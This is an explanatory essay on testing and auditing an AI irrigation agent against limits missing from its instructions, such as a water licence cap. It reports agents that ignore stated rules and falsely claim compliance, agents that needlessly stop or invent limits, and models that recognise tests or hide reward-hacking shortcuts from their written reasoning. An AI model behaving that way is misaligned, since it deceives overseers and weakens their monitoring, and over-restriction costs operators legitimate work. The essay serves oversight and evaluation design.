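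The agent can also report what a limit costs. It could tell the operator that holding at 120,000 m³ will lose about £9,000 of crop and that written approval from the agency would lift the limit. The operator can compare the agent's choices with what staff did in earlier years, much as the researchers compared the two cooling controllers. Each entry on the list should also have a review date, perhaps every spring for the licence. On that date, the agent should check whether the limit has changed, and keep to it until it finds out.

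## Verifying how an agent treats constraints missing from its instructions

Before connecting an irrigation agent to a pump, a supplier will want to verify that it works by checking its behaviour against a specification, a written statement of what the system must do. On our farm, the only specification is the operator's instruction to hold soil moisture at the target until harvest. Any test based on that instruction would fail an agent that stops pumping at 120,000 m³ to stay within the licence.

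Adding "and respect every other constraint that applies" to the specification wouldn't help, because the tester would still need a list of those constraints to tell a pass from a failure. Engineers check separately, in a step called validation, whether the specification describes what people need. But validation works only if somebody notices the omission, and an operator who forgot the licence in spring may well forget it again when reviewing the tests.

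Partial checks are still possible. People can write down the limits they know and enforce them in an execution gate. They can also hide a known limit from the agent and see whether it finds it, which gives indirect evidence of whether it would find limits nobody has thought of. Once the agent is running, they can compare its records with the equipment's meter readings.

### A gate based on soil physics

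Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, built an irrigation controller in which a language model never commands the valve directly. Each day, software converts the sensor readings into the depth of water stored around the roots, and the model proposes how much to add. A simulator predicts the result, and the model can revise its proposal up to three times. Ordinary software then simulates several amounts near the proposal, plus no irrigation and the largest permitted dose. It picks the amount that breaks the fewest physical limits and uses a cost score to settle ties.

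In one example, the soil held 19.7 mm of water and could hold 71.8 mm. The model first proposed 8 mm of irrigation, then cut this to 4 mm when the simulator predicted a higher risk of drainage. It finally proposed no irrigation after the simulator showed that the soil would stay above its lower threshold without any.

The last step is the execution gate. It calculates the largest permitted dose as

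I_max = max(0, FC − S − P)

where FC (field capacity) is the most water the soil can hold before it drains, S is the water already stored, and P is the forecast rain that the soil should retain. If the chosen dose is larger than I_max, the gate reduces it to I_max. Mímir also keeps lessons from past seasons, but these affect only the model's proposals. A mistaken note could therefore make the agent water too little, but could not raise the limit.

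Liu and colleagues tested the system on about 19 crop-years of field records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, without running any real pumps. They scored each controller with a penalty that combines water use, crop stress, runoff and leaching. Mímir's penalty was 100.9, against 134.3 for a standard rule that irrigates once the crop has used half of the available water. In a separate comparison, removing the gate raised the penalty from 147.2 to 259.9 but hardly changed average water use, which suggests the gate matters mainly on a few bad days. The paper doesn't give the weights of the penalty's four parts, so it is hard to say what these differences would mean to a farmer. Liu and colleagues also state that the results don't guarantee future agronomic safety.

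### Adding the licence to the gate

Mímir's published limit depends only on the soil and the rain. If the soil on our 50-hectare farm had room for 25 mm on 10 August, the gate would let through 12,500 m³ in one command. The farm has only 8,000 m³ (16 mm) left under its licence, so that command would exceed the cap by 4,500 m³ even though the gate was working as designed.

Somebody has to add the cap:

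I_max = max(0, min(FC − S − P, 1,000 × (L − U) / A))

L is the licensed volume, U is the volume used so far this licence year, and A is the area of the field in square metres. The factor of 1,000 converts metres to millimetres. The new term is 16 mm, which is less than 25 mm, so the gate now allows 8,000 m³.

The soil limit needs only today's readings and forecast, but the licence limit needs a running total that survives power cuts and software updates. The gate should accept a new value of L only from a person who has the Environment Agency's approval, because an agent that could edit L could raise its own limit.

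A gate has few inputs, and an engineer can test each boundary directly:

| Used so far (m³) | Agent requests (m³) | Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 12,500 | Licence for 120,000 m³ | Allow 8,000 |
| 119,900 | 500 | Licence for 120,000 m³ | Allow 100 |
| 120,000 | 500 | Licence for 120,000 m³ | Allow nothing |
| 120,000 | 500 | Agency has approved 7,000 m³ more | Allow 500 |
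| 112,000 | 500 | River is below the hands-off flow | Allow nothing |
| Unknown | 500 | Flow meter has failed | Close the valve and alert the operator |

An engineer could prove that the total never passes L, but if somebody had entered L as 210,000 instead of 120,000, the farm would break its licence even though the proof still held.

The location of the gate matters too. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and abroad, advises owners of critical infrastructure on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. According to the guidance, language models typically work in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models work closer to the machinery. An irrigation agent that commands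 a pump crosses from the business network to the machinery. The guidance also recommends error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. On the farm, the safest place for this check is the pump's own controller, where the agent can't rewrite it.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

An option that takes less work is to tell the agent the number and trust it. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents broke far fewer rules when the user stated them in the instruction. But *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from stating rules in tests using two simulated environments: ScienceWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments, and WebShop, an online shop. One ScienceWorld rule requires the agent to select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and getting the order wrong can end the experiment immediately.

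| Environment | Runs with a violation, no added rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same code that blocked them. The middle column is more informative, since the agents were given the correct rule and mostly ignored it. However, the rules were procedural and the main tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, so a stronger model might respect a stated legal cap much better.

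Blocking worked best when combined with an explanatory message. In a ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, the message alone raised the task score by 5.65 points but did not prevent every violation. Using both raised the score by 8.63 points and eliminated the violations. A pump's gate should likewise show the agent that 8,000 m³ is left for the year, so that the agent can ration the water instead of repeating a request that the gate will block.

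Zhao and colleagues' system writes its own rules. A language model compares failed and successful runs and fills in a form for one of six kinds of rule, and a fixed program turns the form into code. The system then replays old logs to see what the rule would have blocked. It accepts a rule that would have intervened in at least 30% of the failed runs while blocking no more than 15% of useful actions and 10% of actions in successful runs. The replay is needed to catch rules that block too much. When an early version studied only failures, its proposed WebShop rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs.

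A farm can use the same check on a gate that people wrote. Before switching the gate on, the supplier replays several years of pump logs through it. If the gate would have closed the valve in a wet June with 90,000 m³ left, somebody has probably entered a wrong number.

The system would be much less useful for discovering the licence. It learns from failed runs, and if the score depends only on the crop, the failed runs would be the seasons in which the agent stopped at the cap. The system might even propose a rule against stopping there.

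### A certificate for room temperature

A mathematical certificate aims to show in advance that a controller will keep a system within limits, whereas a gate checks each command as it arrives. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) presents such a certificate for a policy that sets heating and cooling in eight simulated houses in Morocco. The certificate covers only the constraint that the air in all eight zones must stay between 20 °C and 26 °C.

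The proof starts from recorded situations and the temperatures that followed ten minutes later. Ziadi and colleagues estimated how strongly the next temperature responds to small changes in the starting conditions. A new situation that is close to a recorded one must then lead to a similar temperature, and the two can differ by at most

r = L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + L₃ε₃ + L₄ε₄

Each ε is the greatest distance to a recorded situation in one respect, and each L is how strongly the next temperature responds to differences in that respect. The four terms are 0.372 °C for room temperature, 0.277 °C for other conditions such as weather and occupancy, 0.332 °C for the policy's own reaction, and 0.016 °C for outside disturbances, for a total of 0.997 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the limits of 20 °C and 26 °C, or between about 21 °C and 25 °C, then every situation close to the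 records leads to a temperature within the limits.

Ziadi and colleagues estimated the building's responses from simulated data, so the certificate would be invalid if the building can respond more sharply than those data showed. The certificate also doesn't cover a heatwave unlike any in the records. As evidence that the recorded temperatures met the condition, they report that every zone stayed between 20 °C and 26 °C all year, but the proof requires the narrower range.

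The study's main results also come from a different policy than the certified one. Ziadi and colleagues retrained the certified policy for certification with 99% of the weight on comfort. Before that, at least one zone was outside the range in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% under a simple rule-based controller. The 27.6% energy saving they report came from another, uncertified policy, which left the range in 37.8% of time steps.

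Even a flawless certificate of this kind would not cover stale air or Legionella in the hot water tank, because nobody included them in the definition of safety. On the farm, a certificate that soil moisture will always stay at the target would prove that the agent breaks its licence in a dry year.

### Testing with the constraint present and absent

A tester can check how an agent treats unstated limits by leaving a limit out of the instructions and putting evidence of it where the agent could look. *Implicit Intelligence* and *SPOC* did this for phones and household robots. But an agent that always holds back will pass any test that counts only breaches, so the tester also needs cases where the limit doesn't apply.

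Matched pairs of runs test whether an agent respects an unstated limit when it applies and continues when it doesn't. The two runs in a pair have the same weather, soil, crop and instruction. In one, the folder contains the licence for 120,000 m³ and a letter from the Environment Agency refusing the purchase of the neighbour's water. In the other, the letter approves the purchase. The agent should stop at 120,000 m³ in the first run and pump the full 127,000 m³ in the second. Both folders contain a letter of about the same length, so the agent has to read the letter to pass and can't just react to the presence of an extra document.

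With 100 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Agent | Breaches when the cap applies | Needless stops when it doesn't | Pairs with both runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pumps | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always holds | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads the letter | 4 | 6 | 91 |

The first two agents each get half of all runs right, so an average over all runs would hide that they fail in different ways. The last column shows that neither agent can distinguish the two situations.

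Testers should take the volume from the simulated flow meter, because some agents in Lee and colleagues' tests falsely reported that they had followed the rules. Testers should also vary the evidence available to the agent. In some runs the folder should contain no licence, so that the agent has to rely on general knowledge of English water law. In others, the only sign of approval could be a hopeful email from the operator, and then the agent should hold or ask.

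Testers can hide only the limits they know about. Farm managers and agency inspectors should therefore write some of the cases, and the developer should keep whole categories of limit out of training. If an agent trained on water licences also respects a fish-spawning season, which its training did not cover, the tester has some reason to expect it to notice other unfamiliar limits.

### How many runs are enough

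According to CISA's guidance, a language model may respond differently to the same input because developers usually build some randomness into its output. One run without a breach is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect the cap. If the agent breaches the cap with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no breach is seen, setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n.

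| Runs without a breach | Breach rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Showing that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs in which the cap applies, plus the matched runs in which it doesn't. A single breach in those 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630.

Industrial customers may expect far more. In *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said its customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while frontier models "could be at 85%". It is unclear from the remark what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is one pumping season, customers are asking for at most one failure in a million seasons, which would take three million runs without a failure to demonstrate.

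Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If each run covers the 30 days before harvest and the agent makes one two-second decision a day, a run takes a minute. On one machine, three thousand runs then take 50 hours and three million take almost six years. On 100 machines, three million take three weeks.

Making the runs independent is harder. Repeated attempts by the same model tend to miss the same hidden requirement, as Haing and colleagues found with programming problems. Suppose a supplier runs 30 farm scenarios 100 times each and sees no breach. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 3,000 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the breach rate is about 1 in 10. The supplier would learn much more by adding scenarios than by repeating the same ones.

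The scenarios must also resemble real use. Tests set in ordinary summers are weak evidence of how the agent will act in a record drought, when the licence matters most. A result also applies only to the model tested, so the supplier has to repeat the runs whenever it updates the model.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses this possibility in a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Simulated farms contain many clues that they are tests, such as round numbers, a folder with exactly two files, and a river that never carries leaves into the intake.

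If an agent can recognise tests, its measured breach rate can be lower than its real one. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the tests and respects the cap in all of those, but breaches it in 5% of the runs it mistakes for real operation, the same rate as on actual farms. In 3,000 test runs, the tester would see about 15 breaches and estimate a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate. If the agent recognised every test, the tester would see no breaches.

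A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that thinks the river is simulated may pump more carelessly than it would from a real one. It may also suspect a trap and hold back in every run, which leads the tester to overestimate how much it restricts itself unnecessarily.

Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognize by using real logs, scanned letters and the farm's actual folder. A trial in shadow mode goes further, because the agent receives live readings and issues commands while the existing controller still runs the pump. Later, in normal operation, the execution gate can provide similar evidence by blocking and recording any command that requests water beyond the cap. The supplier can then see what the agent tried to do in a real season without the river being harmed.

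Such examples accumulate slowly. If 400 farms use the agent and each approaches its cap once in five years, they provide about 80 relevant seasons a year. Collecting 3,000 would take more than 37 years, so we can use records from real farms to check whether the simulations are realistic, but not to replace the simulations.

### Checking meters, permits and records

Auditing an agent in operation can reveal limits that the test designers overlooked. The auditor needs a record of the sensor readings, the documents the agent opened, its proposed command, the gate's response, and what the pump then did. For each experiment, Liu and colleagues also record the software revision, the model version and a fingerprint of the data. Without the same details, a farm can't tell whether a strange decision came from the model or from a new version of the gate.

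CISA's guidance warns that a robust audit trail for AI decisions may be difficult to create, and that regulations may still require one. It also warns that models can lose accuracy when conditions drift from their training data, and that false alarms distract human supervisors.

The agent's own account can't be the only evidence, but an auditor can compare the total it reports with the flow meter and the electricity bill. If the pump uses 0.1 kWh per cubic metre, pumping 120,000 m³ takes 12,000 kWh. A bill for 12,700 kWh would suggest that the farm had pumped about 127,000 m³, though a worn pump would also use more electricity.

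The timing of the checks determines how much damage an error can do. At 500 m³ a day, an overrun that begins just after a meter reading can reach 15,000 m³ before the next one if readings are monthly, or 3,500 m³ if they are weekly. A farm could read the meter monthly in spring and daily once less than 10,000 m³ remains.

The PDF in the folder may be out of date, so the auditor should also ask the Environment Agency for the current conditions. The auditor can then identify needless caution as well as breaches.

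### Stop commands

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has already scheduled. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) makes this point in its title. On our farm, the agent might load a week of daily watering into the valve's controller on 20 August. If the operator switches off the agent before the session on 24 August, the controller still opens the valve on 24, 25 and 26 August. Those three sessions pump another 1,500 m³, and the last 500 m³ exceeds the cap.

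The supplier can test this in an afternoon by scheduling several sessions, sending the stop command, restarting the controller, and checking that the valve stays shut. The test should also cover requests that the agent has passed to other software or to a contractor with a hired rig.

The command that stops a building's agent should hand control to a fallback instead of switching everything off. According to Lichtenberg's conference report, Venkatarayalu said that shutting a building down for an hour and a half is unacceptable, even for an update. A tester should therefore check that the agent has stopped and measure how long the fans are off during the handover.

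### What written reasoning can and can't reveal

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor or a second model can read it. If the farm's agent wrote "the licence caps the year at 120,000 m³, but the operator wants moist soil until harvest", that would explain an overrun better than any meter reading. Most of the rule-breaking agents that Lee and colleagues sampled had written the rule down before overriding it, so this kind of audit can currently catch many violations.

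Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report that describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with such shortcuts increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

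A rough calculation shows how this could mislead an auditor. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, about 89 of them would have appeared in the model's reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. An auditor who read only the reasoning would report an improvement, even though the number of shortcuts missing from it would have risen from 11 to 46.

It was one small run, and the features Google counted may not correspond exactly to shortcuts. It still suggests fairly clearly that a supplier should penalise an irrigation agent for pumping more than the licence allows, and not for writing "this exceeds the licence" in its reasoning. Penalising the writing may produce an agent that exceeds the licence without saying so.

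Written reasoning may also become less complete for other reasons. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. An auditor can treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of a problem, but should not assume there is no problem when the reasoning doesn't mention one.

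### Which checks suit which response

A deferring agent leaves the licence to other people, so compliance depends mostly on the gate and the meter. Matched pairs can measure the agent's warnings, but they are little use for measuring how much it pumps, since it is supposed to pump the same amount in both runs. The tester records how often the agent warns the operator when the cap applies, whether the message arrives before 25 August, and how often it sends a false alarm when the agency has approved more water. LARA, the test of instructions that conflict with European law, is relevant if the agent's supplier has also told it to refuse illegal orders.

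To test an agent that asks for clarification, the tester needs a simulated operator as well as matched folders. The operator should sometimes give the right answer, sometimes approve everything, and sometimes not reply at all. The tester then checks whether the agent asked only when the answer mattered and whether it closed the valve while it waited. Even if the agent passes, its questions help only if the real operator reads them. The supplier can check this by occasionally sending a question that should be answered no, with the gate set to block the pump whatever the reply. If the operator approves 12 out of 20 such questions, they are probably reading only about 40% of them. At that rate, with the costs in the running case, asking is worse than holding at the cap.

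An agent that assumes unstated limits by default needs to be tested in runs where those limits don't exist. It will rarely breach a limit on its list, so 3,000 runs without a breach may show only that it seldom pumps. Once the agent is in operation, the auditor should ask who confirmed each assumed limit, when, and how much crop has been lost because of it. If nobody can trace a limit to a document, a law or a person, the auditor should consider removing it, but only after asking the people who ran the pump before the agent did.
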